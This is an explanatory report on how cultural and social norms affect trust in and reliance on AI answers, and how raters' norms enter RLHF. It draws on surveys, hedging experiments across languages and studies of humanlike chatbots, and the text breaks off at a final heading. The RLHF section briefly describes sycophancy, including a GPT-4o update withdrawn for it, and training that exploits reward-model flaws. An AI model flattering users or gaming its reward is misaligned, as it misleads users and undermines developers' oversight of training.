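# How social and cultural norms shape trust in AI outputs, and what this means for training on human feedback

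## Trust, norms and training on human ratings

Trust in an AI output, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question, is a person's willingness to depend on it without having checked it. That willingness comes partly from experience of the system and partly from norms, which are the expectations members of a group share about what people do or ought to do, including how they ought to speak. For example, one reader may take "I think" at the start of an answer as a warning, while another may ignore it because polite speakers of their language say it all the time.

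Norms of this kind also enter chatbots through training. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce the sort of answer these people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People whose judgments are used in this training, or to test a finished system, are called raters. Much of the vocabulary is older than chatbots. The study of trust in machines developed around autopilots and factory controllers, and the formula at the centre of RLHF dates from 1952.

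### Preferring, trusting and relying

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets, and it gives him two answers. He prefers the shorter, friendlier one and rates his trust in it six out of seven on a questionnaire. He then calls his pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen. He has stated a preference and reported trust, but he has not relied on the answer, because reliance means acting on it. A company that logged only his choice between the two answers would not know that he called the pharmacist.

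*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and most later work follows this distinction. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the machine. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because practical obstacles can keep people from acting on that intention. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

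People can also rely on AI more than they trust it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical circuits. The students considered teaching assistants the better source but used the chatbot anyway. One knew that it made mistakes and still used it "way more than I probably should". These eight self-reports can establish that trust and reliance sometimes differ, but not how often.

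People overrely when they act on a wrong output and underrely when they reject a correct one. Researchers can count these errors only if they know which outputs were correct, and few studies are set up that way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases and kept 22 experiments from 729 results, all of which checked people's reliance against the correctness of the advice. They argue that trust scores cannot replace this check. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly argues that a high or low questionnaire score is not evidence of good judgment unless we know how well the system performs and what is at risk.

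Records of real conversations have a different gap, because they omit what users do outside the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these cases and otherwise carried on. The remaining 71 percent can't be counted as trust, or even as reliance, because a user who looked the matter up in another tab left no trace in the log. A language model classified the exchanges, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it flagged.

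### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See opened their paper with accidents, including one in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a failed navigation system. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also described paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost their benefits. More trust would have helped at the mills, but on the ship it would have made no difference or made things worse.

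Lee and See recommended calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust falls short of it. They also said trust should be specific. For example, a chatbot might be nearly always right about capital cities and often wrong about drug doses. A user who trusts it moderately on everything would have about the right amount of trust on average, but too little on capital cities and too much on drug doses.

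In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people hard questions about national capitals with answers from an AI agent named Marvin, and asked them either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it scores p − (1 − p) on average, or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish on zero, the same as a player who never did.

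Players could gain only by relying on Marvin selectively, and Marvin's wording was their only clue. Linguists call phrases that signal how sure a speaker is "epistemic markers". These can be hedges ("perhaps it's") or strengtheners ("I'm certain it's"). When strengtheners accompanied right answers and hedges accompanied wrong ones, the 25 players made the correct decision 97 percent of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first twenty rounds, and players relied on those about 73 percent of the time. Their scores were still lower in the later rounds, after Marvin's wording had become accurate again.

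Whether to rely on a chatbot also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, relying on the chatbot would be worthwhile only when p exceeded 0.9, so the same chatbot could be reliable enough for a pub quiz but not for a pharmacy. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, accordingly counts well-founded distrust as a good outcome alongside well-founded trust.

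### Cultural, social and situational norms

In an influential account, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations about others, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Norms in the Wild*. These expectations are about what others do (empirical expectations) and what others think one ought to do (normative expectations). For example, a junior doctor may write "findings suggest" instead of "this is" because her colleagues write that way and would think her rash if she didn't.

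Such expectations can sustain themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a norm as an equilibrium that self-fulfilling expectations maintain, and notes that many norms persist even though they are inefficient and widely unpopular. A rater who marks an answer down for breaking a norm may therefore be reporting what people are supposed to like. That answer might serve the rater just as well as one that followed the norm, or even better.

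Cultural norms belong to a nation, a language community or an occupation. Lee and See used the word culture for cohorts of workers as well as for countries. Hedging in Japanese is well documented. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" by default, while English speakers tend to use more moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people to choose between relying on a chatbot's answer and looking it up, with half the items in English and half in their other language. The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They may discount Japanese hedges because hedging is so common. But they also relied more on confident phrases in Japanese, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

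Social norms, in the narrow sense, are norms that people follow because of what others will think of them. The students in Pal and colleagues' study avoided asking their teaching assistants for help because they expected to look incompetent, but they could ask a chatbot the same question in private. The norm made it embarrassing to ask a teaching assistant without raising the students' opinion of the chatbot's answers.

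A situational norm holds in a particular setting or role, such as a clinic, a classroom or a chat between friends. Biswas and Lin's records contain a possible instance. In conversations about technical problems, uncertain wording from the chatbot was associated with a larger rise in checking questions than in contradictions. When people were seeking information, their replies shifted towards contradiction after the chatbot refused to answer. Norms may explain this difference, since a doubtful "it may be the driver" would be normal during troubleshooting, where the next step is to ask how to find out, while a refusal may seem to breach the role of a source consulted for facts. This is an interpretation, because the records show only which replies followed which wording, and the tasks differ in many ways besides their norms.

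### Experts, casual users and raters

An expert is someone trained in the subject of the output, such as a cardiologist reading an answer about heart drugs. A casual user is someone who uses a general chatbot without training in the subject, such as the same cardiologist asking about inheritance tax. Knowing the subject is different from knowing how AI works, but researchers often combine the two. Raees and Papangelis, for example, put people who know the subject and people who know AI in one category. They found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, which leaves little evidence about anyone else.

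Familiarity with AI also affects trust. *Explicating the trust process* reports work by Ehsan and colleagues in which novices and computer science students interpreted the same machine-generated explanations differently. Some novices trusted a numerical output simply because it was numerical.

Raters need not resemble either experts or casual users. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, place them among the "data workers" whose labour users never see. The training literature calls raters' judgments "human preferences", but the project manager or client often decides which values raters should put first, so a rating can reflect an employer's norms as well as the rater's own. Users are far more varied than raters, and include pupils with homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for company, and people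 writing in a second language.

### How ratings train a chatbot

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard RLHF procedure. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and first fine-tune it on example answers written by people to teach it to follow instructions. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities like tact or tone nobody can write down the one correct answer. RLHF makes use of the fact that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

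A developer samples two answers to a question from the model, and a rater chooses between them. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments of many chatbots, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, explained that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it was right, because it was fuller, or because its caution seemed polite. The dataset records the choice, and training uses it whatever the reason was.

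Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and produces a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference between rewards matters. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, which is correct for a hundred raters who have no preference. It is also correct for two groups of fifty who want opposite things,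 but in that case a single reward for everyone starts to fail.

In the last step the developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and the number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can drive the chatbot towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty does not remove flaws that come from the raters. If raters like to hear that they are right, training favours sycophancy, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew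 an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen answer more probable, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one, with the chatbot's own probabilities serving as the reward. DPO learns from the same judgments as RLHF, so it takes in whatever norms they contain.

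Developers also use rewards that don't need human raters, such as a program that checks the answer to a math problem. No such program exists to judge how much doubt an answer should express or how bluntly it should correct someone.

### From a norm to a model, and on to other people

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper on the UK AI Security Institute's site, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgments enter every stage of the training meant to make AI behave as people prefer, and that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social side of those judgments. The concern is that norms alter the judgments used to train a model, and people with other norms then use that model.

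Researchers have traced the path from human ratings to model behavior furthest for hedging. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in English-language preference datasets chose hedged texts about 9 percent less often than plain ones. They then tested a public reward model trained on those datasets. It gave plain openings such as "the answer is" an average score of 4.03, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means that raters would choose the plain opening 99.7 percent of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters had shown. The comparison is rough because the test used openings with no answer attached. Finally, they found that models from before RLHF produced more hedges than strengtheners, while models from after RLHF produced more strengtheners than hedges.

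Zhou and colleagues studied models from 2023 and observed each link separately. They did not test whether changing the ratings and retraining a model would bring the hedges back. The middle link did appear again in later work. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five also scored a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge.

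In a trained model's output, the rater's norms for expressing confidence do not entirely replace the reader's. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to say how sure it was, it used mostly strong or moderate phrases in English and mostly hedges in Japanese, much as speakers of the two languages do. Japanese readers still faced a greater risk of relying on confident answers that were wrong. Rathi and colleagues estimated this risk by multiplying the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong by the rate at which people relied on confident answers. The result was about 12 percent for Japanese and 7 percent for English.

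## Surveys of trust in AI across countries

Opinion surveys cover far more people and places than the experiments on hedging, which compared speakers of a few languages. But the surveys ask about AI in general, or about a type of use such as healthcare, and not about a particular answer. In most of them, people in poorer countries report more trust in AI, or more enthusiasm for it, than people in richer ones. Several explanations other than culture fit these figures at least as well.

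### Willingness to trust AI in 47 countries

The broadest survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It collected online responses from 48,340 people in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. Seven questions measured trust by asking how willing people were to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share information about themselves so that a system could perform a task, and to "trust AI systems". Answers ran from completely unwilling to completely willing on a seven-point scale, and the published percentages count everyone who was at least somewhat willing. The trust measure therefore combines willingness to rely on AI output with willingness to share personal data, though a person might readily do one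 and refuse the other.

Each respondent answered questions about one of four topics, chosen at random: generative AI, AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. Respondents were most willing to trust AI in healthcare, at 52 percent, compared with 44 percent for generative AI and 42 percent for AI in hiring.

Overall, 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI. The figure was 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones, as classified by the International Monetary Fund, and it ranged from 25 percent in Finland to 79 percent in Nigeria. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), the Melbourne team's summary of the study, suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies more, relative to what they already have, and that they see it as a way to speed up economic progress. For example, a diagnostic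 system is more useful where doctors are scarce. This explanation is based on benefits and doesn't require any difference in norms.

### Excitement and nervousness

In June 2026, the polling company Ipsos published *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), its fifth annual AI survey, covering 32 countries. It found a similar regional pattern: people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI products and to think their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. Worldwide, almost as many people were nervous as excited, and often the same people were both. On average, 46 percent of people said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, so trust depends on whose interests people think an answer serves as well as on its accuracy.

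*Public Opinion* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index report, gives more detail by country for 2025, drawing on the previous Ipsos survey. Southeast Asia was among the most optimistic regions. More than 80 percent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and they were more often excited than nervous. Attitudes vary too much within Asia to treat it as a single category, as Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements about understanding, impact, trust, excitement and nervousness.

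India had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country in the survey, 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by two. It also had the second-highest average trust score in the Melbourne study, after Nigeria. People can become more nervous about a technology because they now depend on it, so the rise does not indicate a collapse of trust.

### Trusting a chatbot with feelings

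The pattern across countries is different when surveys ask about a single use of AI. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and five continental European countries in November 2025, asking whether they had used a chatbot for emotional support, such as managing stress or processing emotions. The share who had was 59 percent in the UK, 49 percent in Spain, and about 20 percent in France, Germany and the Netherlands.

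Only the users answered questions about trust, which covered the chatbot's credibility, its honesty and the safety of sensitive data. Users over 45 reported less trust than younger adults, and those over 65 reported the least. Religious users, married users and those who rated their own social status as high reported more trust. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, British and American users still reported more trust than continental Europeans, and Dutch users reported the least.

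In the Melbourne study, by contrast, Spain scored 4.3 out of 7 on trust in AI, ahead of the UK at 3.9 and the US at 3.8. The two studies' samples are not directly comparable, because one includes people who never use AI. But the different ranking is a reason to doubt that each country has one level of trust that applies to every use of AI.

Country accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in users' trust, so knowing that someone is British rather than Dutch helps little in predicting how far that person trusts a chatbot with their feelings. All seven countries are rich and Western, and the share would probably be larger in a study that included Nigeria or India. Much of the remaining variation may be between people of the same age, status and religion, so the small share for country is not enough to support Amat-Lefort and colleagues' conclusion that demographics explain most of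 the variation.

### Culture and the rival explanations

None of these surveys measured norms, which would have required questions such as whether a respondent's colleagues use AI and whether they would think less of someone who did. Researchers instead infer the influence of culture from the differences between countries that remain after adjusting for age, education and other factors. Those differences also reflect prices, laws, waiting times for a therapist and how well chatbots work in the local language.

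Age is the easiest rival to test. Gillespie and colleagues give the share of people willing to trust AI in several groups:

| Groups compared | Higher share | Lower share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria and Finland | 79% | 25% | 54 |
| High and low household income | 69% | 32% | 37 |
| Some AI training and none | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| Emerging and advanced economies | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| University education and none | 52% | 39% | 13 |
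| Aged 18–34 and 55 or over | 51% | 38% | 13 |

The 13-point gap between people under 35 and those over 55 is too small to explain the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies, even if everyone in the emerging economies were under 35 and everyone in the advanced ones over 55. Gillespie and colleagues also found that the gap between the two groups of countries persisted when they controlled for age and education. The comparisons by income, training, education and age pool all 47 countries, so they also include some of the difference between countries.

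Attitudes to AI also vary by age within countries. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, reports Pew Research Center figures on concern about AI, which is a different measure from trust. In Greece, 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18 percent of those aged 18 to 34. In the UK, the figures were 46 and 31 percent. Older and younger Greeks may differ more in their attitude to AI than most pairs of countries do on average.

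People in richer countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI. The Economics Observatory found that in every country with income per head below about $36,000, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Singapore, which is rich and optimistic, was the clear exception to the trend. Within the Melbourne sample, however, people who placed their household in a high income group were twice as likely to trust AI as those in a low one. Having more money therefore can't be what makes people distrustful, but something about living in a rich country might be. The Economics Observatory reports one suggestion, that workers in rich countries fear AI will replace them, while workers in poorer countries see a chance to modernise and make up for missing skills.

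That suggestion is close to the Melbourne team's own explanation that people trust AI more when they see benefits from it, which has some support. In emerging economies, 82 percent of people said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65 percent in advanced ones. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on the 2025 survey, likewise links excitement about AI to countries' economic outlook. However, people who already trust AI may be quicker to notice its benefits, and a survey that measures both at the same time can't show which came first.

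In the Melbourne data, people who used AI more also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.48. But in 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 percent. Gillespie and colleagues think people learned about the systems' limits by using them. If so, familiarity alone is a poor explanation for high trust in emerging economies.

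The best-supported rival explanation is confidence in institutions. Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model with four predictors of trust in AI. Institutional confidence, meaning the belief that current laws make AI safe and that companies, governments and others will use it in the public interest, had a weight of 0.62. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08. Institutional confidence would account for the level of trust in Singapore, where 81 percent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 percent in the United States. It would also help explain the gap between Norway and Finland, two rich Nordic countries whose average trust scores were 4.4 and 3.2. Norwegians rated the adequacy of current AI laws at 4.3 out of 7 and Finns at 3.3.

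Still, 0.62 probably overstates the effect. A person who trusts companies to use AI in the public interest has already expressed a kind of trust in AI, so the predictor and the outcome overlap. Both also come from the same questionnaire, and anyone who tends to give high ratings will give them for both. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from these data.

### Who answers, and how they use the scale

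Some of the gap between countries may come from the samples. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The Melbourne team used online panels, which overrepresent educated people in emerging economies. In India, 87 percent of respondents had a university degree. If the table's 13-point gap between people with and without a university education held in India, replacing every Indian graduate with a non-graduate would lower India's figure by roughly 11 points. More than 60 percent of Indians in the sample were willing to trust AI, so India would still be far above Finland. This adjustment can't account for people who never join online panels, though. Stanford HAI points out that the survey shows more use of AI at work in emerging economies, whereas data on whole populations show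 AI adoption rising with income per head.

A harder problem is that people in different countries use rating scales differently. Respondents in some countries tend to agree with statements or choose the ends of a scale, while those in others stay near the middle. Suppose a Brazilian and a Japanese respondent would both let a chatbot plan a holiday but not choose a drug dose. If the Brazilian picks "somewhat willing" and the Japanese respondent picks "neither willing nor unwilling", the survey counts only the Brazilian as trusting AI. The Melbourne team had the questions translated and then translated back into English, which checks that the wording matches but not that people mean the same thing by a rating of five.

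Japan's average trust score was 3.5, the same as in France and Germany, yet a smaller share of Japanese people counted as willing to trust AI. This would happen if Japanese answers clustered closer to the midpoint. Such clustering could also explain Japan's low rates of agreement with very different kinds of statements in the Ipsos survey. But a reluctance to agree can't fully explain the Japanese results, because 70 percent of Japanese respondents in the Melbourne study said they were at least moderately worried about AI and only 37 percent said they were excited.

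Comparisons within a country are safer than comparisons between countries, because the same survey-answering habits affect both of the answers being compared. Healthcare was the most trusted of the four uses in 42 of the 47 countries, and in all 47 people rated AI's technical ability above its safety and ethics. Comparisons over a short period are also safer. In Japan, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2024, and the way people there answer surveys is unlikely to have changed that fast.

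### What people mean by AI, and what they do with it

Respondents may also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Nearly half of the people in the Melbourne study did not know that social media platforms use AI. When Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence", one person may think of a translation app and another of facial recognition cameras. Gillespie and colleagues reduced this problem by describing a specific use before asking about it, but even "generative AI" covers both writing a birthday poem and summarising a blood test.

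Answers to such questions are also a weak guide to behaviour. In advanced economies, 58 percent of people said they used AI regularly, but only 39 percent were willing to trust it. Across all 47 countries, about two in three employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. We also cannot tell from the results whether Nigerians trust AI too much or Finns too little, because that requires experiments with answers known to be right or wrong.

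The link between trust and use also varies between groups. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), Amat-Lefort and colleagues analysed 1,343 people from the same seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. Among educated and better-off users, those who trusted the chatbot more also said they used it more often. Among older users and those of lower social status, trust did not predict use. Practical benefits mattered to them instead, such as being able to talk at any hour without being judged. A developer who took frequent use as a sign of trust would misread these users in particular.

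## Experiments on reliance across languages and countries

Experiments can tie trust to particular answers, because researchers choose what people see and record what they do next. Rathi and colleagues compared languages by showing the same bilingual people AI answers in both of their languages. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, compared countries by having people chat with more or less humanlike versions of one chatbot. The Japanese results stood out in both studies. People relied more on AI answers in Japanese than in English, but Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the more humanlike chatbots.

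### How sure models sound in five languages

People attach very different probabilities to the same expression of uncertainty. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, studies have found that people use or interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42 percent. People also take such expressions to mean a higher probability when the event is common, so "possible" rain sounds more likely in Manchester than in Cairo.

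Linguists have found that Japanese speakers often hedge, German and Mandarin speakers often use strengtheners, and French and English speakers mostly use moderate expressions. To test whether language models show the same patterns, Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of the five languages. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Because language models seldom express their certainty unless asked, each prompt included ten worked examples, half with confident phrases and half with uncertain ones. Speakers of each language supplied the phrases.

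Three fluent speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases for certainty on a seven-point scale, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong by majority vote. In Japanese, 59 percent of the phrases were weak, compared with about 4 percent in English. Strong phrases made up 42 percent in English, 53 percent in German and 80 percent in Mandarin. These differences match the habits linguists describe. The balance of examples in the prompt can't explain them, because the examples were split evenly in every language.

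Part of the difference comes from how speakers interpret a phrase. The Japanese raters classed the usual equivalent of "I think it is X" as weak, while the French and German raters classed theirs as moderate. A model that wrote "I think" equally often in all three languages would therefore appear to hedge more in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues also excluded from these percentages any answer without a phrase about certainty. GPT-4o was supposed to include such a phrase every time, but it did so in only 29 percent of its English answers and 23 percent of its Mandarin ones, compared with 77 percent in Japanese. The strong phrases that dominated in Mandarin therefore appeared in about 19 percent of all of GPT-4o's Mandarin answers.

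### Reliance on the same phrases in two languages

For the reliance test, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom reported advanced English. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Participants faced the same choice as in the Marvin experiment, on 30 hard geography questions in each language. They saw only the opening words of each response, so they had to base their choice on the wording.

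French and German speakers relied on hedged and moderate phrases about as much in their own languages as in English, although German speakers relied less on confident phrases in German. Japanese speakers relied more on phrases of every strength in Japanese than in English. Each participant answered in both languages, so differences between people in caution or geographical knowledge can't explain these gaps.

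If readers discount Japanese hedges because they are so common, they may rely more on confident phrases, which are rarer in Japanese. In German, where confident phrases are common, readers may discount them somewhat. This account doesn't obviously explain why people also relied more on moderate phrases in Japanese, and Rathi and colleagues did not test it against alternatives.

### The risk of relying on a confident wrong answer

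Rathi and colleagues' estimate of this risk, reliance multiplied by error rate, depends on the model as well as on its readers. For GPT-4o, the figures were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident answers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

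Multiplying the rate at which people relied on confident answers by the rate at which those answers were wrong gives a risk of 7.5 percent in English (0.6634 × 0.1126) and 11.7 percent in Japanese (0.7891 × 0.1485). GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Japanese accounts for more than half of this gap. If people had relied on confident answers only as often in Japanese as in English, the risk would still have been 9.9 percent (0.6634 × 0.1485), so the extra errors add about 2.4 points and the extra reliance adds about 1.9. In French and German, people relied on confident answers less than in English, but the risk was higher because GPT-4o made more mistakes.

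The smaller Llama model is an extreme case. Its confident answers in Japanese were wrong 70 percent of the time, about as often as its Japanese answers in general, so confident wording didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be right. The risk for a Japanese reader was 55 percent.

### Why more hedging did not protect Japanese readers

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, but a hedge protects readers only if it makes them more careful. Suppose people rely on 80 in 100 confident answers. If they rely on 50 in 100 hedged ones, adding a hedge cuts reliance by 30 points. If hedges are so routine that people rely on 70 in 100, adding one cuts reliance by only 10 points. Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so a wrong answer with a hedge was more likely to mislead them in Japanese.

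Less protection is not the same as none, though, and the risk figure can't show how much there was. It applies to confident answers only, and takes no account of how many there are. A full estimate would add up three products, one each for weak, moderate and strong phrases:

total risk = sum of (share of answers × share of those that are wrong × rate of reliance)

The finding that Japanese readers face about 1.6 times the English readers' risk of relying on a confident error applies to people who already have a confident answer in front of them. It may not hold for GPT-4o's Japanese answers as a whole. In English, 42 percent of GPT-4o's marked answers were strong, so confident errors that people relied on would make up 0.42 × 7.5, or about 3.1 percent, of marked answers. The Japanese figure would be lower if fewer than 27 percent of the Japanese answers were strong. This is possible because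 59 percent were weak, so the strong share could have been anything up to 41 percent.

The calculation also combines error rates from MMLU with reliance rates from geography trivia, where participants couldn't see the answer. Someone who read a full answer to an exam question might notice a mistake. With 45 people per language, the reliance rates are imprecise too. The English rate averages all three bilingual groups, so the gap between 66 and 79 percent partly reflects differences between people who speak Japanese and people who speak French or German. Comparing the same people across their two languages avoids this problem and also shows more reliance in Japanese.

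In everyday use, plain answers such as "the answer is X" may matter more than any of these phrases, because models give them by default and people relied on them even more than on answers worded confidently. Raters' dislike of hedged text may reinforce this default.

The models date from 2024. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which lowers the risk in every language, but readers may well keep their old habits. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's confidence matched its accuracy about as well after translation into Marathi as in English. The study measured confidence with numerical scores, so it doesn't show whether the model's wording follows Marathi habits or how readers would respond. It also found that models were more confident in hallucinated answers than in answers that were wrong because of bad reasoning.

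### Chatting with a more humanlike chatbot

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied a different cue, how human a chatbot seems. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to spend about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68 percent rated it as at least somewhat humanlike. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Surveys of trust show a similar split between emerging and advanced economies.

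Three quarters of the participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked in a questionnaire. But when they described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. They wrote mostly about how well the conversation flowed, whether it understood their point of view, and how fast it replied.

The researchers used these comments to design a second study with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied two things separately, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

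- **Design:** The humanlike design had a human emoji and a local first name, wrote informally and varied the speed of its replies. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies of steady length.
- **Sociability:** The sociable chatbot was warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The unsociable one kept to facts and the task.

After the chat, participants played a trust game for real money. Each started with 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. For example, if a participant sends 50 points, the chatbot receives 150. The participant ends up with 125 points if the chatbot returns half, and 50 if it returns nothing.

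People sent almost exactly as much to the chatbot that was both humanlike and sociable as to the one that was neither. The difference was d = 0.002, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With about 600 people using each version, the study was large enough for a further test to rule out an effect larger than d = 0.20 in either direction.

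The most humanlike version did lead people to write more. With an effect of d = 0.25, its average user would write more than about 60 percent of users of the least humanlike version. The paper's text describes this as a rise in the number of messages, but its chart labels it message length. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, so people may have been matching it.

However, how many points people send to a chatbot depends on how generous they expect it to be. Someone might expect a chatbot to keep the points and still believe what it says about vitamin C. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, which was a reason to send little however friendly it seemed. They measured trust in outputs more directly with a questionnaire, in which they asked whether the chatbot's information was correct. Overall, humanlike design did not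 significantly raise self-reported trust either.

### Opposite results in Brazil and Japan

The averages could hide effects that cancel out. In Brazil, people who used more humanlike versions of the chatbot reported more trust, were keener to use it again and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three were lower among people who used the version with the humanlike design but not the sociability. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese people's familiarity with humanlike machines may make them quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

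This contrast is weak evidence. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or more within a country. The researchers also compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, producing 108 estimates. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance but never registered it because of an upload problem, and they describe the country results as exploratory.

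It is also unclear whether the Japanese participants were reacting to humanness. Participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States rated the most humanlike version significantly higher for seeming human, but those in Japan, India and Egypt did not. The Japanese participants may instead have found emojis and slang from a stranger impolite.

### How Japanese and American people treat AI

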